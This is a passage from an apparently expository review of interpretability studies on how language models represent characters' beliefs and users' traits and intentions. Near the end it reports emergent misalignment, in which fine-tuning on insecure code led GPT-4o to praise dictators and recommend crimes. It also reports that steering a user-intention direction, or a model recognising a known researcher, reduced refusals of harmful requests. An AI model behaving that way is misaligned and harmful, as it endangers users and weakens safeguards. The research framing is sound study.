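The best of these models are from 2025, and newer ones probably score higher. But higher scores won't show how a model reaches its answers.

### Two readings of one story

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) looked inside two chat models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, for a character's belief and the facts at the same time. In one of their stories, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and doesn't see it in the other. Each story comes with a statement about what the pitcher contains, which can be true or false from Noor's point of view and true or false in fact:

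| | "The pitcher contains almond milk" | "The pitcher contains oat milk" |
|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | True for Noor, true in fact | False for Noor, false in fact |
| Noor doesn't see it | False for Noor, true in fact | True for Noor, false in fact |

The researchers trained two linear probes on the output of each attention head at the last token, one for the facts as an all-knowing reader would see them and one for Noor's belief. In Mistral, probes could read the facts accurately from many heads in all but the earliest layers. Probes for Noor's belief did no better than chance on most heads, but they reached more than 80% accuracy on a group of heads in the middle layers.

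The table shows why Noor's belief is harder to read. Whether a statement is true in fact depends only on which milk it names. Whether it is true for Noor depends on the combination of the milk and what she saw, and neither is any help alone. This pattern is an exclusive or, which a weighted sum can't compute. If a head's output were only the sum of one part for the milk and one for what Noor saw, a linear probe could get at most three of the four cases right, or 75%, and ordinary training would usually leave it near 50%. An accuracy above 80% therefore suggests that the model has already combined the two facts, which makes it better evidence than a high score on a property that depends on the statement alone.

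The model could still combine them without representing a belief. The two versions of the story differ in whether Noor "sees" or "does not see" the swap, and a model could learn to reverse its verdict on the statement when it reads "does not see". The probe would then detect the result of that rule.

### Pushing the model toward the character's view

Zhu and colleagues then steered the most informative heads while the models answered questions about what characters believe. They tried random directions, the probe's direction for "true for the character", and a direction from a second kind of probe for "true for the character but false in fact". The table gives the percentage of correct answers on true-belief stories, on false-belief stories, and on both versions of the same story:

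| Steering direction | Mistral: true | Mistral: false | Mistral: both | DeepSeek: true | DeepSeek: false | DeepSeek: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 33 | 31 | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| Random | 97 | 33 | 32 | 72 | 49 | 40 |
| True for the character | 96 | 30 | 29 | 73 | 50 | 42 |
| True for the character, false in fact | 85 | 66 | 58 | 63 | 74 | 38 |

Without steering, Mistral mostly answered with what was true in the story rather than what the character believed. Steering along the direction for "true for the character" made little difference, but steering along the last direction doubled its accuracy on false-belief stories.

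However, that direction amounts to "the character is mistaken", so steering toward it could make the model answer that every character is mistaken. This would raise scores on false-belief stories and lower them on true-belief ones, so the most informative measure is how often the model gets both versions right. Mistral's score on this measure rose from 31% to 58%, so steering made it more sensitive to what the character saw. DeepSeek's barely changed, so most of its apparent improvement was a shift in bias.

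Steering with the direction found on belief questions also changed Mistral's answers to other kinds of questions. When Mistral had to predict what a character would do, steering raised its false-belief accuracy from 30% to 40%. When it had to infer a belief from an action, steering raised false-belief accuracy from 22% to 38% but cut true-belief accuracy from 91% to 73%. The effects are modest, but the direction matters for more than one kind of question, as a representation of belief should.

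### Larger models and harmless changes

*Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of stories to probe the residual streams of 12 models from the Llama-2 and Pythia families. A probe could read the facts of the story with 95% accuracy even in the smallest model, which has 70 million parameters. Probes could read the character's belief with about 80% accuracy in the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 and about 60% in a Pythia model of similar size, which was trained on far less text.

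Post-training raised the accuracy for the character's belief by up to 29 points in the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 and up to 26 points in a similar Pythia model, but it made little difference to the largest Llama-2. Small models' representations of emotion, by contrast, mostly formed before post-training. Perhaps predicting ordinary text is enough to teach a small model to distinguish anger from grief, but not to separate Noor's belief about the milk from the facts.

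As a control, Bortoletto and colleagues trained probes on shuffled labels. These scored at chance, which counts against memorization but not against surface correlates.

They also changed the prompts in ways that shouldn't affect what the character believes. They put ten random tokens before the statement, added an unrelated statement from another story, or specified that the statement was about the end of the story. These changes generally made the character's belief harder to read, while accuracy for the facts stayed at about 95% or higher. The only change that made the belief easier to read was stating the character's initial belief outright.

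A few stray characters wouldn't change a reader's idea of what Noor believes. These models therefore do poorly on the test of whether a reading stays the same when the wording changes. They date from 2023, and newer models may have more robust representations.

Bortoletto and colleagues nonetheless improved the answers by steering models with a vector, the average difference between the activations for right and wrong completions. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model, the share of stories answered correctly in both the true-belief and false-belief versions rose from 47% to 91%. But accuracy also rose from 84% to 97% on the true-belief versions, which don't require separating the character's view from the facts. The vector therefore probably does something more general than making the model take the character's perspective, such as making correct answers more likely.

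### Looking up what Carla believes

Probes can show that a belief is readable at some point in the network, but not how the model works it out. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces this process in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open chat model with 80 layers. In one of the paper's stories, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and Carla then fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model should answer "coffee" if asked what Carla believes the cup contains, but "unknown" if asked what Bob believes it contains, because he didn't see her fill it.

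The researchers propose that the model answers the question about Carla in four steps:

1. It gives each character, container and drink an ordering label. Bob, the bottle and beer are each the first of their kind, and Carla, the cup and coffee are each the second. The labels record only the order, not the names.

2. It binds the items that belong together. At the word "coffee", it stores copies of the labels "second character" and "second container" next to the label "second drink". At "beer", it does the same with the labels for the first of each kind.

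3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model copies their labels to the last token of the prompt. An attention head there finds the place in the story with matching labels, which is the word "coffee", and brings back the label "second drink".

4. A later attention head uses "second drink" to find the word "coffee" again, and this time it brings back the word itself.

Prakash and colleagues call the third and fourth steps lookbacks. In a lookback, the copy of the labels at the last token serves as a pointer. The matching copy in the story serves as an address, and the information stored beside it is the payload. The pointer produces the attention query, the address produces the key, and the value carries the payload. Because the query matches the key, attention brings the payload to the last token.

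Storing labeled information for later suits a model that reads from left to right. When it reaches "coffee", a later question could still be about Carla, Bob or the price of the drink, and storing the information avoids working out everyone's beliefs about everything in advance. Sofroniew and colleagues suggested that a model might similarly retrieve characters' emotions when they matter instead of holding them continuously.

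### A patch that produces a third answer

The most convincing test of this account uses a second story, in which Carla first fills the cup with tea and Bob then fills the bottle with another new drink. The question is still what Carla believes the cup contains. The correct answer is "tea", which is the first drink mentioned, whereas the correct drink in the original story was the second.

The researchers copied the activation at the last token, a colon after "Answer", from the new run into the original run. They did this at one layer at a time and recorded what the original run then produced. There are three possible outcomes:

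- If the activation doesn't yet carry anything that determines the answer, the original run should still produce "coffee".
- If it carries the payload, the word itself, the output should change to "tea".
- If it carries only the pointer "first drink", the original run should look up the first drink in its own story and produce "beer".

The prediction "beer" is surprising because it isn't the answer in either run and the new story doesn't mention beer. The model consistently produced it when the researchers patched any layer from 34 to 52. When they patched layers after 56, it produced "tea" in all 80 cases. The activation therefore carries the pointer in the earlier layers and the word in the later ones, and the model retrieves the word between layers 52 and 56. A simple association between Carla and particular drinks would hardly explain this result.

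To test the earlier steps, the researchers reversed the order of the two sentences, then patched the activations at the two drinks from this version into the original run. When they did this in layers 33 to 38, the model switched to the wrong drink, as it should if the drinks' activations hold the addresses. They also swapped the labels at the characters and containers. The answer switched again when they held the activations at the drinks fixed. It stayed the same when they let those activations change, as the account predicts, because the pointer and the address then change together and still match.

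### When one character can see another

The researchers next told the model that Bob can observe Carla's actions but she can't observe his. Bob should now also believe that the cup contains coffee. But the labels stored at "coffee" are for Carla and the cup, so looking up Bob and the cup finds nothing.

Prakash and colleagues propose an extra lookback. The model creates a label for the sentence about who can see whom, leaves one copy at that sentence as an address, and passes another to the later tokens as a pointer. When it processes the question about Bob, it uses this pointer to retrieve information about Carla, whom he observed, and can then use her actions to answer.

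To test this, they patched activations from a story in which the character can see the other into one in which the character can't. Patching the sentence about visibility changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink, but only in layers 10 to 23. Patching the question and answer tokens worked only after layer 31. Between those ranges, the answer changed only when they patched both places together. A lookback would produce this gap, because replacing only the pointer or only the address leaves the two mismatched.

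The researchers are less sure what the model retrieves. They suspect it is Carla's ordering label, but they can't tell from stories with only two characters.

### How far the account reaches

Each experiment used 80 examples, all of which the model answered correctly, so the results show how the model succeeds but little about why it fails. The stories came from four simple templates. The prompt also included instructions to track each character's beliefs and an explanation of how characters form them, which a model continuing a novel doesn't get.

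A more important limit for studying belief is that no character in the sample stories believes anything false. Each container is filled once, so a character either knows what it contains or doesn't. Sally's case is harder because the model has to keep track of her belief about the box after the ball has moved.

The researchers' check on BigToM, the collection that includes the stories about Noor, is important because its characters do hold false beliefs. As before, patching the last token moved a pointer and then a word or phrase, and it did so in almost the same layers (33 to 51 for the pointer, after 59 for the word or phrase). In one example, the patch changed the model's answer from almond milk to oat milk. But Prakash and colleagues couldn't run all their experiments on the BigToM stories, and they call this evidence preliminary.

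They also found that the labels occupy quite different directions in the two sets of stories. The labels therefore don't seem to meet Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of uniformity across subjects. The model may follow the same procedure in both cases, but a probe that finds the labels in restaurant stories might well fail on Noor's story.

The same patches gave similar results in Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B, both chat models that do well on the task, so the account extends to other models. Many smaller models do poorly on the task. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example, answered 35% of questions correctly without the sentences about visibility and 9% with them. When a story had three characters, three containers and three drinks and specified who could see whom, even the larger models failed to answer consistently. A scene with three people is still simple, so this is a serious limit on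 what the mechanism can do in those models.

### A belief or a record of who did what?

The ordering labels are clearly representations in Harding's thin sense. They carry information, the model uses it, and a wrong label produces a specific wrong answer. It is less clear that they represent beliefs. In the basic story, the labels at "coffee" connect Carla, the cup and the drink, forming a record of who filled what. The model could use this record to answer "What did Carla pour?" just as well as "What does Carla believe the cup contains?" A useful experiment would patch the pointer from one question into the other. If the model still answered correctly, the lookup would probably not be specific to belief.

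The visibility step comes closer to representing a belief, because whether Bob can see Carla changes the model's answer about what Bob believes without changing what is in the cup. Still, the model could be applying a rule that any character who can observe an action gets access to the record of it. People use a similar rule to good effect, but it covers only a small part of what they know about beliefs. They also know that someone can see something and misunderstand it, forget it or refuse to accept it.

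Anything that tracks several people's beliefs has to connect each belief with its owner. The lookback mechanism does this, and researchers can change it with predictable results, so it would be a mistake to dismiss it as mere lookup. It is the best evidence so far that a language model can attach a mental state to the right person, at least in simple stories. The evidence for robustness is weaker, because the character's belief became harder to read after harmless changes and the labels moved between sets of stories.

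The evidence doesn't yet show that models represent Sally's belief in a way that has the range of effects her belief would have. If she thinks the ball is in the box, she will look there, tell Anne it is there and be surprised to find the box empty. Changing one internal state of the model should change its predictions of all three. The effect of Zhu and colleagues' steering carried over only weakly from questions about beliefs to questions about actions, and Prakash and colleagues tested only direct questions about beliefs.

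A model might also use the same mechanism for things that have no beliefs. For example, a photograph taken before Anne moved the ball would still show it in the box. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) compares how models handle outdated photographs with how they handle mistaken people.

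## Is belief tracking specific to minds?

A language model could get questions about Sally right for three different reasons. It might have machinery for reasoning about other minds, which it wouldn't use for an outdated photograph. It might have memorized the usual plot of false-belief stories, in which a character leaves the room and later looks for an object in its old place. Or it might have a general way of handling outdated information, whether in a person's mind, a photograph or a computer program.

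### A food truck, a photograph and a list

Sahin and colleagues compared these explanations in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open chat model, and repeated some of the work in Google's Gemma-2-27B. In one of their stories, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away, and the owner then moves it to Juniper Lane. The model must predict where Alice would go to find the truck. In the matching true-belief story, she watches the owner move it. The photograph version replaces Alice with a photographer, who takes a picture either before or after the move, and the model must predict where the picture shows the truck.

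The third version is a few lines of Python. `b = a.copy()` makes a separate copy of the list `a`, so a later change to `a` doesn't affect `b`. `b = a` only gives the same list a second name, so `b` changes too. The model must output what `b` contains after the change. A copied list therefore corresponds to Alice's belief when she misses the move.

The researchers patched the output of one attention head at a time, at the last token of the prompt. They paired stories with the same answer to separate the answer itself from whether Alice's information is out of date. Suppose the truck moves from Elm to Juniper without Alice seeing in the first story, and from Juniper to Elm while she watches in the second. Alice would go to Elm in both. If a head carries the answer "Elm", copying its output from the first story to the second should change nothing. If it carries the information that Alice is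 out of date, the model should switch to Juniper, which is wrong in both stories.

Heads with this effect were mostly in layers 29 to 35. Other pairs, in which the answer differed but Alice was equally well informed, revealed heads that fetch the answer, mostly in layers 36 to 46. When pairs differed in both ways, the sum of a head's two effects almost perfectly predicted the result of patching it (*r* = 0.98).

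The same middle-layer heads mattered in all three versions. Across the model's 1,920 heads, the effects for belief correlated at 0.90 with those for code and 0.76 with those for photographs. Most heads have little effect, so these correlations depend mainly on the few with large effects.

Steering is a stricter test, because two tasks could use the same heads for different purposes. The researchers took 22 of the middle-layer heads and computed the average difference in their outputs between outdated and up-to-date prompts, separately for the belief, photograph and code versions. They then added each difference as a steering direction while the model answered questions about people. Compared with a random direction of the same size, the belief direction moved the answer 20.9 logits toward the other location, the photograph direction 23.2 and the code direction 15.6. Each logit multiplies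 the odds by about 2.7, so even the code direction multiplied the odds of the other answer by about six million.

Photographs thus worked slightly better on beliefs than beliefs did, even though the researchers had computed the belief direction from the same prompts they tested it on. The table gives each effect as a percentage of what the task's own direction achieved:

| Source of the direction | Belief questions | Photograph questions | Code questions |
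|---|---|---|---|
| Belief stories | 100% | 68% | 36% |
| Photograph stories | 111% | 100% | 39% |
| Code | 75% | 23% | 100% |

This is strong evidence that the model tracks beliefs with general machinery. Memorized stories about people who leave rooms would hardly explain why a direction derived from Python code changes the model's prediction of where Alice goes. But the sharing is only partial, and much weaker when the test questions are about code.

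### Out of date, or mentioned first?

A flaw in the stories could produce the same results. When Alice's information is out of date, the answer is always the location mentioned first, and otherwise it is the one mentioned second. The middle-layer heads might therefore register "use the first place mentioned", a rule that doesn't involve beliefs or photographs.

Sahin and colleagues checked this with code, where they could put the answer at the same position whether or not the list was a copy. Patching the heads still changed the answer, with effects roughly 89% to 99% as large as before. This makes the positional explanation unlikely, but they didn't run the same check on the stories about people.

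They also tested whether the signal affects where later heads attend. In false-belief stories, the heads that retrieve the answer gave 11.5% of their attention to the old location and 3.5% to the current one. When they subtracted the average difference between false-belief and true-belief stories just before those heads, the heads attended more to the current location, but the answer switched to that location in only 5% of stories. Adding the difference in true-belief stories switched 31% of answers to the old location. The signal evidently guides the later heads, but other information also affects the answer.

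### What could still be specific to belief

Sahin and colleagues say that their results don't rule out additional computations specific to belief. They found heads that serve several tasks, but other heads may serve only one. Their tests covered two models and three simple story templates.

An obvious place for such computations is the step where the model works out that Alice didn't see the truck move, which has to happen before it can register that her information is out of date. A Python program doesn't require the model to reason about who can see what. The researchers patched only the last token, so their experiment captures the result of the inference about Alice but shows little about how the model reaches it.

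Steele, Wen and Han (2026) examined this step more directly in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, comparing stated beliefs ("Anna believes the cup is blue") with beliefs the model must infer. In one text, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them do it. Changing whom Carol saw changed the model's answer about her belief in about 99% of cases. When the text stated Anna's belief, adding a sentence about what she saw left the model's answer unchanged in at least 95% of cases.

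Yet the model seems to store stated and inferred beliefs in much the same way. The researchers searched for a subspace, a small set of directions in the model's activations, that controls the answer when they replace the activation's values along those directions with values from another text. In the base models, a subspace trained on stated beliefs also controlled inferred ones, and vice versa, at 74% to 97% of full strength. Any machinery specific to belief may therefore be involved mainly in inferring beliefs, and less in storing them.

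### A switch between belief and reality

Steele and colleagues also asked how a model keeps a belief separate from the facts. A typical text reads "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They found a subspace at the color word that controls the model's answer about Anna's belief. It controlled the answer about reality almost as well, at 87% to 95% of full strength in models from the Qwen, Mistral and OLMo-2 families. They call this subspace a value slot because it holds "blue" or "red" without determining whether the color belongs to Anna's belief or to reality.

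The separation between belief and reality happens at the end of the question, in what the researchers call a router. They copied a small part of the activation from a text in which someone has a belief about a different object of a different color, such as a green box. The model then answered a question about Anna's object with blue, the color she believed it was, when it would normally have given the true color, red. If the copied part had carried the color itself, the model should have answered "green". This happened in every case. Copying a separate subspace made the model answer with the true color in the same way, and neither subspace could substitute well for the other.

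In OLMo-2-7B, removing the belief router cut accuracy on questions about belief from 96% to zero, and removing the reality router cut accuracy on questions about reality from 100% to 2%. Removing either router had almost no effect on the other type of question.

A companion paper suggests that this machinery is not specific to minds. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, gave the cup one color in reality and another in a painting, a dream, the past, a hypothetical situation or someone's belief. In three small models, they trained a subspace to switch the answer in one of these contexts and applied it to the others. Transfer averaged between 0.71 and 0.89, where 0 is the effect of a random subspace and 1 is the effect of the subspace trained on the context being tested. Belief was no more separate from hypothetical situations than other kinds of context were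 from one another. The router therefore seems to distinguish reality from alternatives to it, including beliefs.

Three features of the study limit what it implies about false-belief tasks. The beliefs in its texts are all stated outright, and Qwen2.5-3B, one of the models used, doesn't reliably infer beliefs from what characters see. A simple average difference between contexts also steered the model no better than random directions did, so the result depends on subspaces that the researchers optimized to switch answers. (In the food-truck study, by contrast, average differences were enough.)

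The main limitation is that each of these texts contains only one alternative to reality. When a text included both what Alice used to believe and what she believes now, larger models used separate routers for the two, and neither router worked on the other belief. Keeping Bob's beliefs separate from Carla's presumably also takes more than a mechanism that distinguishes reality from everything else.

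### How much do word patterns explain?

The Python result is evidence against the explanation that models rely on memorized stories, but a model could still rely on more general patterns of wording. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 open models on 192 short passages. Each passage mentions both locations twice, and the set balances which location comes first and which comes last, so a model can't score high by preferring one position. Trott, Jones and colleagues wrote the passages for *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022) to be new to GPT-3, but newer models may have been trained on them.

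Only 14 of the 41 models responded reliably to whether the character had seen the object move. Average accuracy was 56.4%, and guessing would give 50%. The best models reached 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for people.

The researchers then used each model's probabilities to predict the answers of 613 people. Adding whether the character had seen the move improved the predictions for every model, so people track something about knowledge that these models' probabilities don't capture. Trott and colleagues take this as a sign that human belief reasoning may depend on more than exposure to language. But they did not test the strongest models, and GPT-5 makes almost no errors on short false-belief stories, so the size of the gap reflects the limits of these models more than the limits of what can be learned from language.

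Word patterns seem able to explain the tendency to treat "David thinks" as a hint that David is wrong. Trott and colleagues found this bias in both people and models, with the size of the human effect near the middle of the range for models. Because people have the bias too, finding it in a model is only weak evidence that the model lacks representations of belief.

### When the ability appears

If belief tracking builds on general record-keeping, models should learn to track objects before they learn to track false beliefs. Rivière and colleagues found this order in the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, which learned to report where an object was earlier in training than it learned to attribute false beliefs. Size alone wasn't enough, since Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters stayed at chance after training on about 300 billion tokens. The OLMo 2 models that succeeded were trained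 on roughly 4 to 5 trillion tokens, but the smallest OLMo 2 model, with 1 billion parameters, failed despite training on 4 trillion.

The late improvement may reflect a growing preference for the object's original location rather than better belief tracking. Accuracy on one kind of false-belief passage rose suddenly near the end of the main training run, just as accuracy fell on true-belief passages ending in "thinks". Such a preference would cause both changes. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) describes a similar crossover between OLMo 2 models of different sizes, in which the small models have more trouble with false beliefs and the larger ones have more trouble with true beliefs.

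Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest training models on text without any of the standard false-belief stories, which would be the most direct test of memorization. It would also be useful to know when the heads that register outdated information form. Sahin and colleagues couldn't determine this from finished chat models, but OLMo 2's developers have published versions from throughout training, so researchers could check whether such heads handle photographs and copied lists before they handle beliefs.

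### The comparison with the human brain

The photograph task comes from psychology, where Zaitchik used it with preschool children in 1990. Brain researchers later adopted it as a control for false-belief stories. According to Sahin and colleagues, imaging studies since Saxe and Kanwisher's in 2003 have found that the right temporoparietal junction, a region toward the back of the brain's right side, responds substantially more to false beliefs than to the same information in photographs, maps or signs. Economic games and stories about moral intentions also activate it. Many researchers conclude that people have brain mechanisms specialized for thinking about minds.

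This conclusion is disputed. In 2011, Callejas and colleagues asked whether the comparison tests theory of mind or working memory. If people find it harder to keep an outdated photograph in mind than an outdated belief, the brain response could reflect that difference in difficulty rather than whether a story involves a mind.

The human evidence also conflicts less with the model results than it seems to. Brain researchers subtract the response to photographs from the response to beliefs, which removes whatever the two share, while Sahin and colleagues looked for that shared part. A brain could have both a general mechanism for outdated information and a region for thinking about minds, and the subtraction would reveal only the region.

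The signals also differ in content. In a 2022 study by Bio and colleagues, activity in the right temporoparietal junction carried information about what someone believed, but not about whether the belief was true. By contrast, the middle-layer heads in Qwen signal that a record is out of date but not what it contains.

Two groups have applied the brain researchers' method to language models. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) gave 16 models ten false-belief and ten false-photograph stories. They then picked the 1% of units (single numbers in the activations) that responded most to belief. Setting these units to zero hurt performance on false-belief tests no more than zeroing random units did. Zeroing units that responded more to hard than easy arithmetic did more damage.

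*On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) used 1,400 items and 20 models, and did find that removing the selected units lowered performance on theory-of-mind tests, by 0.25 on the scale of the study's statistical model. But this was only 0.06 more than the loss from removing units that didn't distinguish minds from controls. The selected units also mattered for understanding irony and other indirect language, and for keeping track of objects. So even units chosen because they respond differently to minds seem to have more general functions. The method is crude, though, because a model can represent a belief along a direction that involves thousands of units, and removing 1% of them may barely affect it.

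### Is a general record still a belief?

A model could still represent Alice's belief if it handled that belief with the same machinery it uses for a photograph. Harding's conditions require an internal state to carry information, affect the output and be capable of error, but they allow it to have other uses. A spreadsheet uses the same kind of cell for ages and prices, and a number in the age column is still someone's age. Shared machinery also helps a model meet Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of uniformity, since one method of decoding should work across many subjects. Steele and colleagues mention such criteria but take no position on whether their router meets them.

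A belief, unlike a photograph, guides what a person does. Alice goes to Elm Avenue because she believes the truck is there. The questions in the food-truck study were about behavior: where Alice would go, what hair color Jennifer would tell a shop assistant, and where Sarah would look for a library book. A signal taken from photographs changed the model's predictions. The general machinery therefore affects what the model expects people to do, as a representation of belief should.

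However, the signal is only part of such a representation. It marks a record as out of date, but the model must also represent what the record contains and whose it is. The signal also provides little information about true beliefs. If Alice watched the truck move, the model can answer using the truck's actual location, without representing that she believes anything.

A better test would use situations in which beliefs and photographs behave differently. After the truck moves to Juniper Lane, a friend might wrongly tell Alice that it is back on Elm Avenue. Alice might believe the friend or not, but the claim can't change what a photograph shows. Sahin and colleagues haven't tested repeated changes of this kind. If the same heads tracked Alice's changes of mind but kept the photograph's contents fixed, there would be little reason to deny that the model represents her belief, even if those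 heads also track things other than beliefs. If the model instead kept relying on the last thing she saw, it would be tracking her past observations rather than what she believes.

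## Do language models infer the intentions, knowledge and traits of the people they read?

A false-belief story includes the facts a reader needs to work out a character's belief, such as who was in the room and what they saw. Writers rarely give such information about themselves. The customer with the broken washing machine, for example, doesn't mention their education, how much they know about washing machines, or what they will do if the shop refuses to help. All of these can affect what the customer writes next, so Andreas's argument implies that a good predictor of text should infer them.

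If a customer writes "I want a refund", a model can copy the goal from the text. But if the customer only mentions that their sister is about to buy a washing machine, the reader has to infer that they hope for better treatment. Traits, such as stinginess or skill at chess, last much longer than goals and show in what a person writes about many subjects.

Intentions are harder to label than emotions or beliefs. An experimenter can set a character's belief by deciding what the character sees, and people can say afterward how an event made them feel. But an intention concerns something that hasn't happened yet, and the writer may never reveal it. The same polite request for a repair could come from someone who wants a working machine or someone collecting evidence for a lawsuit. When writers do reveal an intention, they often do so by asking for something, and a probe may then detect only the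 request.

*CEI* (2026), a benchmark of how well models understand what people mean beyond their literal words, compares two sources of sarcasm labels. In one dataset, Reddit users had marked their own sarcastic comments with "/s". In the other, writers said whether they had meant their texts to be sarcastic. Models trained on the tagged comments learned signs of sarcasm that differed substantially from how people intend it.

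### The skill of a chess player

Chess ratings are unusually good labels for a trait, the player's skill. For *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two small transformers on 16 million games from Lichess, an online chess site. The models received each game as a string of characters, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and learned to predict the next character.

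Karvonen then trained a linear probe on activations from turns 25 to 35 to tell whether White's rating was below 1550 or above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time on the larger model and 69.3% of the time on the same network with random weights, since even random activations keep some information about the moves. Training the model therefore raised the probe's accuracy by about 21 percentage points.

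Karvonen also steered the models with a skill vector, computed for example from 2,000 games between strong players and 2,000 between weak ones. The larger model played 5,000 games in each condition against the lowest level of the chess program Stockfish. The table shows the percentage it won:

| Starting position | Skill subtracted | No steering | Skill added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 11.9 | 69.6 | 72.3 |
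| After 20 random moves | 5.9 | 16.7 | 43.2 |

Karvonen offers a possible explanation for the second row. Random moves look like the work of terrible players, so a model that predicts what such players would do next should play badly. The model could evidently play much better from these positions than it did without steering, as one would expect if it had been imitating weak players.

However, the model may be estimating the quality of the game rather than the skill of a player. Chess sites usually pair people with similar ratings, so a probe trained to predict White's rating could be relying on information about both sides' moves. Games between a master and a beginner would show whether the model keeps separate estimates for the two players.

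### What a chat model assumes about its user

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for representations of the user's traits in the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model. They had language models write 13,900 conversations in which the user has a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. After each conversation they appended an unfinished sentence such as "I think the age of this user is", and they trained linear probes on the activation at its last token.

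To steer the model, the researchers used a second set of probes, trained on activations at the end of the user's message. They pushed the model toward opposite values of a user trait, such as high and low status, while it answered 30 questions per trait. GPT-4 then had to match the two answers in each pair to the two kinds of user.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, later checked how much of the probes' accuracy the wording alone could explain. Garg trained a classifier on the words and letter combinations in the same conversations, without using a language model. The table gives the results as percentages:

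| | Age | Gender | Education | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25 | 50 | 33 | 33 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 98 | 94 | 96 | 97 |
| Classifier on the wording alone | 98 | 92 | 97 | 96 |
| Successful steering | 100 | 93 | 100 | 97 |

The wording of the imaginary users' messages predicts every trait about as well as the probes do. These users evidently wrote so much in character that counting words was enough to tell them apart. A control task with random labels wouldn't have revealed this. Garg concludes that the probes' accuracy can't establish whether the model represents its user.

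The steering results are better evidence, because the prompt stays the same. When a user asked about traveling to Hawaii, the model suggested both direct and connecting flights. After Chen and colleagues set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it said no direct flights were available. But the steering direction may include talk of budgets as well as status. Their dashboard, TalkTuner, shows users the probes' estimates of their traits and lets them change those estimates.

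In *What Kind of User Are You?*, the same group (Chen, Wu and colleagues) found directions for these four traits in several other open chatbots. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) applied probes to users' self-introductions, some of which explicitly mentioned the user's demographic group, and the probes reached 100% accuracy.

Such scores may be a poor guide to how well probes work on ordinary conversations. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes of this kind on messages with explicit cues about the user. Across three models, the probes had average F1 scores of 0.98 or 0.99 on similar messages, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on real conversations.

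Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, compared conversations that differed only in whether they contained a demographic cue. In five models, the strength of an internal signal correlated (up to 0.87) with how much the cue changed the model's recommendations. Removing the signal could suppress the cue's influence, often more effectively than telling the model to ignore demographics. This is good evidence that models use such signals. But the researchers' ability to remove one trait's influence without disturbing another's varied greatly by model and trait.

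### The user's knowledge and intentions

The traits in these studies are mostly broad demographic categories. Education is a poor guide to what a particular user knows, since a history professor may know nothing about washing machines. A tutor needs to know whether a student understands one step, and probes for education don't test whether a model tracks anything so specific.

Holmov and colleagues came closer to testing whether models infer intentions. They used real conversations in which the users' true traits were unknown, so they asked the model multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of each user, including whether the user had good intentions, and treated its answers as its beliefs. They then learned to compress the model's activation at the end of a conversation into 128 numbers. When they added these numbers to a copy of the model that hadn't seen the conversation, the copy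 tended to give the same answers about the user as the original.

In one Llama model, editing the 128 numbers changed the targeted answer 78% of the time, compared with 21% for ordinary steering and 13% for a random direction. But the edits were imprecise, and also changed answers about other attributes 37% of the time.

When the researchers edited the user's apparent intentions from hostile to benign, the model refused the same harmful requests less often but still refused most of them. Editing the user's gender had about as little effect as a random change. The refusals therefore depended only partly on the wording of the request.

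It is less clear that the model represented the user's intention. The direction for good intentions was almost parallel to the directions for trusting AI, tolerating its errors and having a friendly style, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91. The direction might represent suspicion in general, or editing it might make the request itself seem less harmful. Either would affect refusals even if the model didn't represent what the user plans to do.

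Newer models also react to who the user is. Coding tools often put the user's e-mail address in the prompt, and models can recognize some authors by their style. *User awareness in frontier models*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, reports that models including Claude Sonnet 5 can become less suspicious of potentially harmful requests when they recognize the user as a particular AI researcher. The effect varies between models and between researchers. The models could be associating a name with a kind of conversation rather than inferring what that person wants.

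### The same code for a different reason

One fine-tuning experiment comes close to a controlled test of whether models infer intentions. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which the assistant's code contained security holes that the user hadn't asked for. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, for example by praising dictators or recommending crimes, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that this happened in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to a larger set of 48.

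Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same insecure code, but with requests explaining that the code was for a computer security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared. The model had learned to write the same code, but in this context the code was no longer evidence that its author was malicious.

Bayes' rule shows why the reason should matter. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a programmer is malicious. Malicious programmers put an unrequested security hole in half of their programs, and honest ones do so in 1%. After one program with such a hole, the chance that the programmer is malicious is

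*(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01) = 0.34*

After two, the chance is 96%. But if the user asks for a security hole and both kinds of programmer would provide it, the chance stays at 1%.

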